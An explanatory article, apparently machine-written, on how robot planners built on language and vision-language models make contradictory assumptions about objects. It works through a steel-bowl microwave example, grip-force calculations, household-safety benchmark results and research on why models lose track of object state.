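# Detecting contradictory assumptions about objects in robot plans before the robot acts

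## What does it mean for a robot's plan to contradict itself about an object?

A language-conditioned robot takes its instructions in ordinary language. When someone says "put the cups in the dishwasher", the robot's software has to turn that sentence and the camera images into movements of an arm and a gripper. There are two main ways to build this software. One uses a planner, usually a language model or a vision-language model (VLM, a model that takes images and text and answers in text). The planner writes a list of steps for a separate controller to carry out. The other uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and the instruction directly to movements, usually without a written plan.

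Many systems combine the two. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) contrasts "flat" VLAs, which go from instruction to movement in a single model, with hierarchical systems, in which a VLM planner directs the VLAs below it. The VLA π0.5 is in between. As Kadam and Parsa explain in *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), it is one network that predicts a short subtask in text before it predicts movements. In their formula for a hierarchical system, the high-level model receives the instruction and the images so far, and outputs an intermediate result such as a subtask. The low-level model receives that result, the current images and the state of the robot's own body, but not the instruction. So if the user says "steel bowl" and the planner outputs "bowl", the low-level model that moves the arm never receives the word "steel".

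### What a step takes for granted

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) defines a plan as an ordered sequence of actions. The usual way of describing those actions comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a problem-solving program for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. Each action has a name, preconditions (what must hold before the action) and effects (what the action makes true, and what can no longer be assumed true). When the robot goes from place *a* to place *b*, the program removes the statement that the robot is at *a* and adds one that it is at *b*. The program assumes that anything the action does not name stays the same. Without that assumption, it would have to prove after every movement that each box in the room was still where the robot had left it.

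The same convention applies to facts about a bowl. A bowl that is steel at the first step of a plan is still steel at the last, because no kitchen action has the effect of turning steel into ceramic.

STRIPS would not apply an action unless it could prove the precondition from its current model of the world. A language model that writes a plan has no such check. It predicts each token from the ones before, as Ren, Dixit and colleagues describe in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), and the preconditions mostly go unwritten. *SafeMind* (2025), on safety risks in robot agents, has a sample plan for putting a bowl in the microwave and heating it: find the bowl, pick it up, find the microwave, open the door, put the bowl in, close the door, start the oven. The steps are sensible, but none mentions the bowl's material, which the last step depends on. An *assumption* here is anything that must be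 true of an object for a step to work or be safe, whether or not the plan states it. Handwritten preconditions have gaps too. Grigorev and colleagues say that planners built on PDDL, the standard language for describing actions by preconditions and effects, often overlook essential ones, such as whether a container is empty before the robot fills it.

Given the instruction "Warm the leftovers in the steel bowl in the microwave, then hand the bowl to my father," a planner might produce five steps.

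| Step | What must be true of the bowl | What the step changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up the steel bowl | It is steel and holds the leftovers | The bowl is in the gripper |
| 2. Put it in the microwave | It fits, and it is upright | The bowl is in the oven |
| 3. Close the door and run the microwave | It is not metal | The food and the bowl are hot |
| 4. Take the bowl out | It is in the oven, and the gripper can stand the heat | The bowl is in the gripper |
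| 5. Hand it to the father | It is cool enough for bare hands | The bowl is in his hands |

Read down the middle column and two pairs of entries refuse to fit.

One pair of assumptions conflicts over material, because step 1 picks up a steel bowl and step 3 needs a nonmetal container for the microwave. Metal reflects microwaves, so the food cooks unevenly and the oven may be damaged, according to the US FDA's guidance page *Microwave Ovens*. USDA's *Cooking with Microwave Ovens* also lists metal pans as unsafe to use, and although it allows small pieces of smooth foil, that exception doesn't cover a steel bowl.

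Material is a *fixed property*, meaning it does not change during the task, and this limits the possible repairs. Reordering the five steps would not help, because the bowl would still be steel when the oven starts. The planner has to use another dish, heat the food another way, or get another instruction from the user.

The other pair concerns temperature. USDA advises heating leftovers until they steam, then letting them stand and checking that they have reached 165 °F (74 °C). The FDA points out that hot food heats its container, even one that microwaves cannot heat. So step 3 leaves the bowl hot, step 4 does not cool it, and step 5 requires it to be cool. Temperature is a *changeable property*, one that actions or time can alter, and here an extra step is enough to fix the plan. The robot can wait for the bowl to cool, or it can set the bowl on a tray and hand over the tray. With the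 tray, the bowl can stay hot because the father doesn't have to hold it. The tray is probably the better repair, because a steel bowl cools along with its contents, and by the time it is comfortable to hold, the leftovers may need reheating.

### One object, one time

A *contradiction* is a set of assumptions about the same object at the same time that cannot all be true. The timing matters because a robot's actions can change an object. Suppose a plan has the robot lift a full jug, pour the water into a pot and put the empty jug on a rack. The jug is described as both full and empty, but the descriptions are consistent because the robot pours out the water in between. Without the pouring step, they contradict each other because the jug would still be full when it reached the rack, where it is supposed to be empty. A checker that only searched for opposite words would flag both versions of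 the plan. To tell them apart, it has to track how each step changes the jug.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* quotes Aristotle as holding that the same thing cannot both belong and not belong to the same thing at the same time and in the same respect. The condition "in the same respect" matters for robot plans too. A frying pan can have a hot base and a cool handle, so a plan that contains both "the pan is hot" and "the pan is cool" may only leave out which part each statement refers to.

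Most clashes between object properties also lack the explicit form "P and not P". Aristotle's logic separates contradictories, such as "steel" and "not steel", of which exactly one is true of the bowl, from contraries, such as "steel" and "ceramic". An object can't have both properties in either kind of pair at the same time and in the same respect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. But both contraries can be false, since the bowl might be glass. The words alone don't show that "steel" excludes "ceramic", or that steel is a metal, so a person or a model must supply that knowledge before a contradiction can be derived from the two assumptions in the table.

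### A formal definition

Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, a benchmark that gives VLAs instructions with broken premises, put the idea into symbols. A premise is something the instruction itself takes to be true of the scene. They gather three sets of conditions:

- P(x), the premises and requirements of the instruction x;
- W(E, s₀), the relevant facts of the scene E in its initial state s₀;
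- C(E), the physical constraints, together with the affordances, meaning what each object allows a robot to do with it.

A task is *premise-conflicting* when no feasible execution E starting from s₀ satisfies every condition in P(x) ∪ W(E, s₀) ∪ C(E). Otherwise it is premise-consistent. Hou and colleagues make the conditions "temporally grounded", meaning that each one applies to particular moments of the execution, so a jug can be full at the start and empty at the end without creating a conflict.

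For the steel bowl, P(x) requires the food to heat in that bowl in the microwave, W(E, s₀) records that the bowl is steel, and C(E) rules out metal in a running microwave. No execution satisfies all three. However, "Warm the leftovers in the steel bowl" might only tell the robot where the leftovers are now. In that case the task is feasible, because the robot may heat them in a ceramic dish and then return them to the bowl. The conflict also appears only if C(E) contains safety rules as well as physical limits. The physical conflicts in the benchmark are interactions that a robot cannot physically carry out, whereas a robot can run a microwave with a steel bowl inside but shouldn't. There seems to be little reason to leave safety rules out for a robot in someone's kitchen.

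The temperature clash is different because an execution with a tray satisfies every condition. On this point the task is premise-consistent, even though the five-step plan contradicts itself. The definition covers every possible execution of a task, while a plan describes only one, so a planner can write a self-contradictory plan for a task that a more careful planner would manage easily. It is more worrying when a planner produces a consistent plan for a premise-conflicting task, because it can do so only by dropping a requirement or getting a fact wrong.

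### Consistent and true

The information needed to detect a conflict depends on where the conflict lies. Some conflicts lie wholly within the instruction or the plan. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, uses the example "Give me the red wooden block without touching it". Hou and colleagues also have a family of such cases, and note that all the evidence is in the language. On the strict reading, the steel bowl belongs here because the user has said "steel". Given the rule about metal in microwaves, a checker could find this conflict without camera input.

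Without the word "steel", the instruction "Warm the leftovers in the bowl in the microwave" is reasonable, and the obvious plan for it is internally consistent. But the plan conflicts with the scene if the camera shows a steel bowl. Detecting that conflict requires comparing the plan with an image or with some record of what the image contains. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that makes this comparison. The model receives the same image as the planner and looks for steps that the image contradicts, such as opening a drawer that is already open, picking up a milk carton that is not in view, or describing an object by the wrong colour, material or shape. The prompt also lists faults that can be found without an image, such as closing a container before putting the object in.

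Yeke and colleagues use "false premise" for a narrower set of conflicts with the scene. Their example is "Turn off the monitor" when the monitor is already off. Acting on that premise wastes a movement, whereas assuming that a steel bowl is safe to microwave can ruin the oven, so results on one kind of false premise may not apply to the other.

A plan can also be consistent but wrong. For example, a robot's vision model might label a glossy white bowl as ceramic when it is enamelled steel. The planner would then treat the bowl as ceramic at every step, and the robot's description of the scene would also list it as ceramic. A solver that received the plan and the description as logical statements would find no conflict, and the robot would put a metal bowl in the microwave.

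A set of statements is consistent if all of them hold in some possible kitchen, and true if all of them hold in the actual kitchen. A consistency check tests only whether the statements could all be true together. The enamelled bowl and the plain steel one pose the same danger, but the robot's data lists only the plain one as steel, so a check can detect a contradiction only for that bowl.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that Text2Motion tests whether a sequence of robot skills is geometrically feasible before running it, but establishes feasibility only under the skill models and scene representation it uses. In an experiment in *PLanAR* (2026), a robot arm had to put three fruits into a bowl, and a person took the second fruit out of its grip and returned it to the table. A version that executed a symbolic plan without checks continued as though it still held the fruit, as did a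 version in which a VLM predicted a list of actions. The full system was designed to detect such changes by checking preconditions and effects at each step, and to replan. The plan in this experiment was true when the planner wrote it and became false later, whereas the enamelled bowl was never ceramic. The symbolic plan's logical form did not prevent the error with the fruit, and there is no reason to expect it to work better with a mistaken label.

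Sometimes even a good camera can't determine an object's properties. The USDA describes a test for unlabelled dishes that involves putting the dish in the microwave beside a cup of water, running the oven on high for a minute, and feeling the dish. If it is warm, there is metal in the material or the glaze. Checking a plan for internal contradictions could not replace this physical experiment, which reveals a fixed property of one particular dish.

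### Ambiguity and missing information

Robots get many instructions that are defective but not contradictory. Ren and colleagues open with a case that looks very close to the running example. The user says "place the bowl in the microwave", and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. This instruction is ambiguous, not contradictory, because it has more than one reading and at least one of them works. Ren and colleagues want the robot to ask which bowl. *Introspective Planning* (2024) uses the same scene and request, but its model selects the plastic bowl, with the explanation that microwaves are not designed to contain metal. In effect, it resolves the ambiguity by rejecting the reading that contradicts the microwave rule. If both bowls were plastic, this would not work and the robot would have to ask.

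Missing information is also different from contradiction. Yeke and colleagues give the example of "Move that over there", said with no pointing hand and no earlier conversation, which does not determine what to move or where. An object's properties can also be missing. If the user says only "the bowl" and the robot cannot identify the material from its camera, the bowl may or may not be metal, and a plan to microwave it relies on a guess that it is not.

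Yeke and colleagues want the robot to abstain in all of these situations, which means acknowledging the uncertainty or asking for clarification instead of acting. What it should ask depends on the defect. It can ask "Which bowl?" if there are two bowls, or "Is this bowl metal?" if the material is unknown. If there is only one bowl and it is known to be steel, neither question helps, and the user has to give up part of the request or accept a different way of doing it.

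## What physical harm can follow?

The steel bowl could burn the father or ruin the oven, and the main safety standard for machines counts only the burn as harm. That standard is ISO 12100. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft of its second edition, defines three linked terms:

- a *hazard* is a potential source of harm;
- a *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard;
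- *harm* is physical injury or damage to health.

Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) quotes the 2010 edition, which defines hazard and harm in the same words.

In the five-step plan, the hazard appears at step 3, when the bowl gets hot. The bowl can't hurt anyone until someone is close enough to touch it, so the hazardous situation begins at step 5, when the father reaches for the bowl, and the harm is the burn.

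The standard does not cover damage to property or domestic animals, although according to a note in it, the same method works for them. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety checker on the same chain but defines harm more broadly, as "injury or damage". The broader definition suits a household robot better, since much of what it can damage is crockery, furniture and appliances.

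### From a property to an injury

**Temperature** can break things as well as burn people. If a robot pours boiling stock into a glass jug and then puts the jug in the refrigerator, the first step makes the jug hot, but the second requires it to be cool. *IS-Bench* (2025), a test of household robot agents, includes a safety principle for this case because uneven heating can break the container. Frozen food causes a similar conflict. If a plan takes fish from the freezer and fries it at once, the frying step requires thawed fish, but the fish is still frozen. *HomeGuard* (2026), a safeguard for household robots, has a rule against putting frozen food straight into hot oil because the oil splashes.

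**Sharpness** usually doesn't change during a task. Slicing a lemon requires a sharp knife, but handing it blade first to a child later in the plan assumes it is blunt. Waiting won't make the knife safe, but the robot can cover the blade or offer the handle.

A robot can easily lose track of what a container holds, because the container looks the same whatever is in it. The robot might fill a spray bottle with bleach to clean the sink and, twenty steps later, spray a salad from the same bottle as if it held water.

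Whether a container is **sealed or open** matters most when it is heated. A jar of soup is safest to carry with the lid tight, but the lid must be loose during heating so that steam can escape. A plan that carries the jar and then heats it, with no step to loosen the lid, assumes that the jar is both sealed and open. The jar may burst if the lid is tight, or spill soup on someone while being carried if it is loose. In *GuardianBench* (2026), a set of household scenes for testing whether models notice risks, the robot's action targets a chemical or hazardous liquid in 193 of 1,512 cases and a pressurised container in 76.

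**Material** conflicts can arise when a planner fixes another problem in its plan. To keep metal out of the microwave, it might replace the steel bowl with a microwave-safe plastic one, then finish the sauce in the same bowl on the stove, where the plastic isn't safe. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a test of planning in hazardous kitchens and other rooms, lists plastic on a hot stove under its most severe class of hazard.

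**Fragility** conflicts often involve a second object. A plan for packing a box might have the robot wrap a wine glass because it is fragile, then rest a cast-iron pan on it as though the glass could bear the weight.

### The grip force for a jug

**Mass** determines how hard a robot has to grip. Suppose a gripper holds a jug between two upright fingers, each pressing with force F. Friction lets each finger support a weight of up to μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Together the fingers must support the jug's weight, mg, so 2μF ≥ mg, which gives

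F ≥ mg / (2μ).

With a friction coefficient of μ = 0.4, an empty jug of 0.1 kg needs a grip force of about 1.2 newtons (N) per finger. With a litre of water in it, the jug weighs 1.1 kg and needs about 13.5 N per finger.

Suppose the plan is to pick up the empty jug, fill it under the tap, carry it to the table and pour. If the robot sets its grip force only once, at the start, the grasp assumes a 0.1 kg jug throughout, although the pouring step assumes one that weighs 1.1 kg. Doubling the grip force to 2.5 N as a safety margin hardly helps, because that supports only about 0.2 kg. The jug starts to slip once it holds about 100 ml of water, and the robot drops it long before the pouring step.

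If the jug is already full and standing on the counter, a weak grip does less damage, since the fingers slide up the sides and the jug stays where it is. A grip that is nearly strong enough is more dangerous, because the robot may lift the jug and then drop it halfway across the kitchen. A grip force of 14 N can hold the full jug still, but accelerating it upwards at 2 m/s² takes 16.2 N. If water on the outside halves the friction, holding the jug still takes 27 N.

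The robot can't grip everything hard, because 13.5 N might crush a thin plastic cup. Suppose the cup's wall buckles at 5 N. The same formula shows that the fingers can then lift at most 0.41 kg by the sides. Holding a heavier cup this way would take more than 5 N, but keeping it intact would take less than 5 N, so no grip force works. An object can be both heavy and fragile, as a large glass vase is, so finding the contradiction requires calculating the forces. Supporting the cup from below repairs the plan.

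### What safety tests of planners have found

Four sets of tests measure how often language models and VLMs write hazardous plans. None tests contradictions separately, so the relevance of each set's results depends on which hazards it includes.

In *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a framework called SAFEL to test 13 language models on EmbodyGuard, a set of 942 household scenarios. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios in PDDL, software discarded those without a valid plan, and two experts reviewed the rest. Just over half contain a malicious instruction that the robot should refuse. The others pair an ordinary instruction with a danger in the surroundings, such as a request to boil the kettle when a live wire is lying on the floor beside it.

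Twelve of the 13 models refused at least 82.8% of the malicious instructions, and all 13 accepted every ordinary one. Planning was much harder for them. OpenAI's o1 did best, producing a safe and complete plan for 44.75% of the ordinary instructions. GPT-4o did so for 41.75%, and four smaller models never did. The prompt even gave the models the desired end state, which in the kettle scenario includes making the wire safe. Most of o1's failures were due to missing steps, which occurred in 34% of all scenarios. Another 12.25% failed because of errors in the formal planning language, which reveal little about o1's grasp of physical danger.

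Son and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify what should be true at the end of a task. The six best planners were all worse at identifying states of a single object, such as "slippery", than relations between two objects, such as one being inside the other. o1 scored 70.6% on states and 93.8% on relations. This suggests that models have particular trouble with object properties. However, the prompt for generating the ordinary scenarios required the hazard to come from an object that the instruction does not mention. EmbodyGuard therefore mostly tests whether a planner detects a nearby hazard, and less whether its assumptions about one object are compatible.

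*A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafePlan-Bench, a benchmark of 2,027 tasks in eight hazard categories. A rule-based detector checks plans for unsafe actions and unsafe final states. Two planners based on GPT-4 wrote safe plans for 82.49% and 83.25% of the tasks. These figures are not comparable with o1's 44.75%, because a plan counts as safe here whether or not it completes the task. Most violations were in the final state, as when a robot cooks a meal and leaves the stove on. Such a plan can be consistent throughout but lack the final step of turning off the stove.

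In preliminary trials, Huang and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence in each action. Average confidence was above 85% even in plans that human judges found unsafe, so a robot that stopped only when its planner reported low confidence would probably have continued.

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues) tested 16 agents driven by vision-language models in a physics simulator, using 161 scenarios that contained 388 risks. The agents received camera images and chose one action at a time. An agent might discover that a plate was dirty only after opening the cupboard, and wiping the plate after putting an apple on it counted as a failure. With a general reminder about safety, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of its tasks but only 33.8% safely. Gemini-2.5-pro safely completed the largest share, 42.5%.

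The agents were worst at precautions that had to come before an action, such as letting a hot container cool before putting it on a plastic surface. A plan that skips such a precaution assumes that the precondition already holds. Gemini-2.5-pro scored highest but took only 30.3% of these precautions. GPT-4o rarely came up with the safety conditions itself but could usually meet them when the prompt listed them, which raised its score from 16.7% to 94.1%.

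CAPSafe has the most hazards that depend on object properties. Farag and colleagues gave nine language models written descriptions of each object, including its material and temperature, so vision errors can't explain the failures. The models judged 1,000 single actions and planned 243 household tasks with about 12 potential hazards each. Qwen3-32B recognised 91.8% of the unsafe actions, but at best 50.8% of its plans avoided every hazard. It seems that a model can recognise that putting metal in a microwave is unsafe and still include that step in a plan.

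Gemini-3-pro did best. When it was given examples of safe plans, written guidelines and a chance to revise its draft, 78.19% of its plans were both safe and successful, compared with 35.80% without this help. Even with the help, about 15% of its plans were unsafe. In 62% of those, the problem was the state of the room afterwards. The rest, roughly 6% of all its plans, had a hazard during execution.

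Across the nine models, with the same help, the plans left 57% of the hazards they encountered unaddressed. They dealt with 32% through a corrective action, such as washing a dirty plate, and with 11% by choosing a safer object, which is necessary when a plate meant for the microwave is metal. Farag and colleagues don't break these figures down by property, so it is unclear whether planners have more trouble with fixed properties than with changeable ones.

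| Test | Hazards that turn on what an object is like | Hazards that do not |
|---|---|---|
| EmbodyGuard | Flammable wrapping on a sandwich in the toaster | A pet shut in a washing machine |
| SafePlan-Bench | Groceries stored on a cooktop | Stove left on, refrigerator left open |
| IS-Bench | Unsuitable material in the microwave, fragile objects placed high up | Tap left running, cupboard left open |
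| CAPSafe | Metal plate in the microwave, cloth on a hot burner | Microwave left on, drawer left open |

"On" and "open" are changeable properties too. But when a robot leaves a cupboard open at the end of a task, no later step needs it closed, so the plan has no contradictory assumptions about the cupboard. In IS-Bench, 75.8% of the risks call for a precaution after an action, and many of these are like the open cupboard. The benchmark's overall safety scores therefore don't measure how often plans contain contradictory assumptions.

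### Simulated failures and real accidents

All the planning failures counted in these four tests happened in text or simulation, and the jug and cup are hypothetical. None of the four studies documents a real injury or breakage.

Their failure rates also don't measure how often accidents would happen. ISO defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and that probability depends partly on whether anyone is nearby. In IS-Bench only the agent changes the scene, so nobody walks up to a stove the agent has left on. A real kitchen could be more dangerous because people could be near the stove, or safer because a robot with touch sensors may feel a jug slipping and tighten its grip.

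To link a real accident to a contradiction, investigators would need a record of the plan and of the object's state at each step. If a robot drops a full jug, the planner may have treated it as empty, the water level estimated from the camera image may have been wrong, or the finger pads may have been worn. Investigators could not tell which of these happened by looking only at the broken jug.

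## Why do language models make incompatible assumptions about the same object?

A language model that writes a plan token by token doesn't normally keep a record of each object's state. Unless prompted to, it doesn't list in its output which containers are full, which surfaces are hot or what the gripper is holding.

This cause of contradictory plans has the best experimental support. Experiments also show that VLMs sometimes answer based on what is typical instead of what is in the image. Three other causes are plausible but have less direct evidence. A planner may accept any assumption in the instruction, it may guess properties that the camera can't show, and the robot's perception, planning and control software may make different assumptions about the same object.

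### Early tests of coherence

Two older studies tested whether language models' answers about objects fit together. For *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?*, Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) had people sketch how the parts of 100 everyday things are arranged, then derived 11,720 true-or-false questions from the sketches, such as whether a tree's trunk is above its roots. GPT-3 answered 54% correctly. Macaw, a smaller question-answering model, answered 59% correctly, the same score as answering "true" every time.

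To measure coherence, Gu and colleagues set the correct answers aside and compared each model's answers with one another, using four rules:

- "Next to" must hold in both directions.
- "Surrounds" cannot hold in both directions.
- If A is above B, then B is below A.
- If A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C.

In cases where a model's own answers made a rule apply, GPT-3 broke the rule 43% of the time and Macaw 19%. One model answered both that an egg's yolk surrounds the shell and that the shell surrounds the yolk.

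GPT-3 and Macaw contradicted themselves in different ways. GPT-3 judged only 13% of the statements true, and it did worst on rules where one true statement requires another to be true, such as "if A is above B, then B is below A". Macaw judged 58% true and did worst on rules where one true statement requires another to be false. Some of the contradictions may therefore arise because the models judge each statement separately and tend towards one answer.

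Gu and colleagues also built a repair layer, which used a solver to find the set of statements with the highest total model confidence that broke none of the four rules. For example, if a model gave "the shell surrounds the yolk" a confidence of 0.9 and "the yolk surrounds the shell" 0.6, the solver would reject the second statement. The repair removed all the violations and raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for GPT-3, to 70%, and by 20 for Macaw, to 79%. Between a fifth and a third of the repaired answers were therefore still wrong, even though they were consistent with the rules.

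Suppose a robot's planner is 90% confident that a bowl can go in the microwave and 70% confident that it is steel. A solver that resolves the conflict by confidence alone would reject "steel", and the robot might then microwave a metal bowl. It would be safer for the robot to respond to the conflict by checking what the bowl is made of.

*Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (Storks, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested contradictions that develop over a sequence of events, unlike those in the statements about eggs and trees. Its dataset, TRIP, contains pairs of short stories that differ in one sentence. In one pair, Ann unplugs the telephone in both stories, then hears it ring in one and writes in a book in the other. The model has to pick the plausible story, find the two conflicting sentences in the other, and identify the physical states behind the conflict. Unplugging the telephone cuts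 its power, and the telephone needs power to ring, so these events have effects and preconditions, like the actions in a robot plan.

Storks and colleagues trained three language models on these tasks. The best model picked the plausible story 73% of the time. At most 22% of answers also identified the two conflicting sentences, and at most 9% also had the right physical states. They broke down the errors of one model, RoBERTa, on a separate set of stories. In 31% of cases, it labelled the states in the conflicting sentences correctly but didn't detect the conflict.

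Because of this gap, accurate descriptions of objects are not enough for robots. Something also has to compare the facts about an object with what each step requires. The lack of such a comparison may also explain why, in tests by Farag and colleagues, Qwen3-32B recognised most unsafe actions but still wrote many hazardous plans.

### Newer models on similar stories

*Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) tested more recent models on Italian stories modelled on TRIP. With three worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B correctly classified 88% of the stories as plausible or implausible. It found the clashing sentences in 65% of the implausible stories, and in 36% it also identified the right physical state. A Llama model adapted to Basque reached 40% on this last measure.

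Models have almost certainly become better at finding such conflicts since 2021, when the best scores were 22% and 9%. The size of the improvement is hard to judge, because the Italian stories use simpler sentences and the models judged them one at a time instead of in pairs. Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, so its scores probably understate what current models can do.

Llama-3.1-70B found 74% of the conflicts in implausible stories where a sentence had been replaced, but only 56% where two sentences had been swapped. In one story with a replacement sentence, water gets cold in a running microwave. In one with a swap, George puts a glass in the microwave and only then fills it with water. No sentence in a swapped story is odd by itself, so the model has to work out what state an object is in at each point. It has to do the same for a robot plan with sensible steps in the wrong order.

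These results don't show whether the gap in TRIP has closed, because Bengoetxea and colleagues gave credit for physical states only when a model had already found the conflict. A model that got both states right but missed the conflict would have failed.

### Losing track of an object's state

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models write complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, then ran the plans in a program that updates every object's state after each action. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17 error-free plans. GPT-5.4 had 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 11. Some plans told the robot to pick up an egg while it was already holding a bowl, open a refrigerator that was already open, or pour from an empty container, as in the earlier example of the full-and-empty jug.

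Lu and colleagues also tested adding two instructions to GPT-5.4's prompt, separately and together: to predict how each action would change the state of the kitchen, and to check for hazards. They counted immediate failures, which stop the next action, separately from latent ones, such as using an unwashed board for salad after cutting raw chicken on it.

| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan |
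|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.75 | 1.11 |
| With state tracking | 0.69 | 1.13 |
| With hazard checks | 1.57 | 0.55 |
| With both | 0.47 | 0.34 |

Tracking states cut immediate failures by 61%. Because only the prompt changed, this is good evidence that the lack of a written record causes some of the errors. But tracking had no effect on latent failures, perhaps because the model didn't list contamination among the states. With both additions, 54% of GPT-5.4's plans had no errors, while every plan from Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, still had at least one.

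Other experiments examine what goes wrong inside the model. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested whether Gemma-4-26B could track three to five objects through a series of swaps without writing out its reasoning. When the model failed, it could still report the swaps but had not worked out where the objects ended up. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that models track a situation less accurately as changes accumulate, and that the situation's growing complexity doesn't fully explain the decline.

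One possible reason is that the model never updates a picture of the whole scene. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes a test that uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. If the model updates its picture as it reads, a probe should be able to recover every object's location at any point. If it works out locations only on demand, a probe should find only the contents of the box in the question. According to *WMIP* (2026), a study of state tracking in 18 models, probes and interventions on three open models support the second explanation, that the models gather the relevant facts when the question arrives.

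If planners work the same way, that would help explain their mistakes. The question "Is the jug full?" prompts the model to collect everything it has read about the jug. A planner writing "put the jug on the rack" isn't asked that question, so it may not collect that information. This is an inference from question-answering tests, though, and larger models may behave differently.

In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), Song, Han and Goodman report that earlier information disrupts the retrieval of later updates much more in language models than in people. If an instruction begins with "the full jug", the planner may go on treating the jug as full after the robot has poured out the water. Song and colleagues also point out that models generate plans step by step without a mechanism for detecting and correcting earlier mistakes.

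### When the plan has no place for the state

Sometimes the format of the plan causes the incompatible assumptions. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, studied tasks whose steps take different amounts of time and can overlap. When four models wrote plans directly for Robotouille, a set of ten simulated kitchen tasks, none of the plans succeeded.

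Some plans began by picking something up without establishing that the robot's hand was empty. Others used a pot at a table where the robot had never put it, or gave a piece of chicken one cooking action when it needed three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to a mismatch in representation, not the models' ability, because all four models failed in the same ways. The plans recorded neither what was in the robot's hand nor where the objects were. Many also failed at the first or second action, when there was little history to track. So these errors show what happens when a plan leaves out this information, but are weaker evidence of whether a model forgets it.

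Zhang and colleagues then built a benchmark that doesn't require plans to track the robot's hand or the location of objects. On average, 40% of the plans that models wrote directly were correct. Some plans still contained contradictions. For example, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a plan for a fryer that holds one item at a time. The plan starts frying fish at 0 seconds, which takes 8 seconds, and adds potato at 3 seconds, so the fryer would have to be occupied and free at the same time. Delaying the potato until the fish is done would remove the contradiction.

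*STEP* (Gramopadhye, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026) represents the state explicitly. In its test task, a person starts building a structure from five blocks with two simulated robot arms, then hands over to a planner. For each block, a VLM records what it rests on, whether it is standing or lying, which way its top faces, and where it sits on any block beneath it. The VLM then proposes the remaining actions and predicts how each one will change the record. Software compares each predicted record with the finished structure, cuts the plan off at the closest match, and prompts the VLM for further actions from there.

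When the person had completed 30% of the task, the robot could carry out 85% of the actions that GPT-4o proposed with this method, compared with 64% without a state record. At 90% completion, the difference was one percentage point. In a smaller trial of 45 cases, the record raised the share from 69% to 83% for GPT-5.1 and from 77% to 84% for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o scored 72% without the record in that trial, so the newer models were not reliably better at tracking state without it.

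The record probably accounts for only part of the gain. STEP's plans were about three actions shorter on average, which left fewer chances to fail. The plans without a record also lacked details such as how to orient a block, and Gramopadhye and colleagues filled these in at random when scoring the plans. The method is also slow, taking about 148 seconds per run compared with 18.

### Assuming the typical object

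A planner can also err by assuming an object is like most others of its kind. Soup bowls in microwaves are usually ceramic or plastic, so a model may treat a steel bowl as one of those even when the image shows metal.

Researchers test whether models rely on association by showing them pictures that break expectations. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) pairs ordinary images with altered ones in which an object, a number or an attribute is unusual. A model that gives the ordinary answer for the altered image is relying on association. Tools for inspecting the image helped in some settings, but not reliably. *CounterCount* (2026) uses the same approach for parts such as ears and wheels, whose usual number a model can give without using the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), all eleven VLMs did worse on questions that were written directly from the image and contained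 fewer clues to the answer.

These tests show the effect exists, but they measure wrong answers about images, not contradictory plans. If the planner treated the bowl as ceramic throughout, the plan would be wrong but consistent. A contradiction arises when the planner bases some steps on the image and others on familiar patterns. It might write "pick up the steel bowl" because the image shows steel, then "microwave the bowl" because that step usually follows in recipes. Lu and colleagues found a similar influence from recipes. Models often left out washing a dirty egg before cracking it, a step that recipes rarely mention.

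### Accepting what the instruction takes for granted

Suppose a user says, "Take the cold pan off the lit burner and hand it to me." The planner may copy "cold" from the instruction and plan to hand over the pan with no protection. But the pan is likely to be hot because the burner is lit, so a careful person would question the word "cold" before touching the handle.

Song and colleagues cite several studies in which faulty or unsolvable maths problems misled language models. They also report that models favour information that fits the assumptions already in the prompt. Both findings make it plausible that a planner would build on a false premise instead of flagging it. Maths problems are very different from physical tasks, however, and benchmarks with robot instructions, such as that of Yeke and colleagues, test this behaviour more directly.

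### Guessing what the camera can't show

An opaque kettle looks the same whether it is full or empty, and a hot pan often looks like a cold one. If nobody supplies the missing fact, the planner has to request it, have the robot test the object, or assume a value. If it makes a new assumption at each step that depends on the property, the assumptions may contradict each other.

Suppose five steps depend on whether the kettle is full, and at each step the planner has an independent 90% chance of assuming it is. The chance that all five assumptions agree is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 59%. The other 41% of plans would contain a contradiction unless a step in between filled or emptied the kettle.

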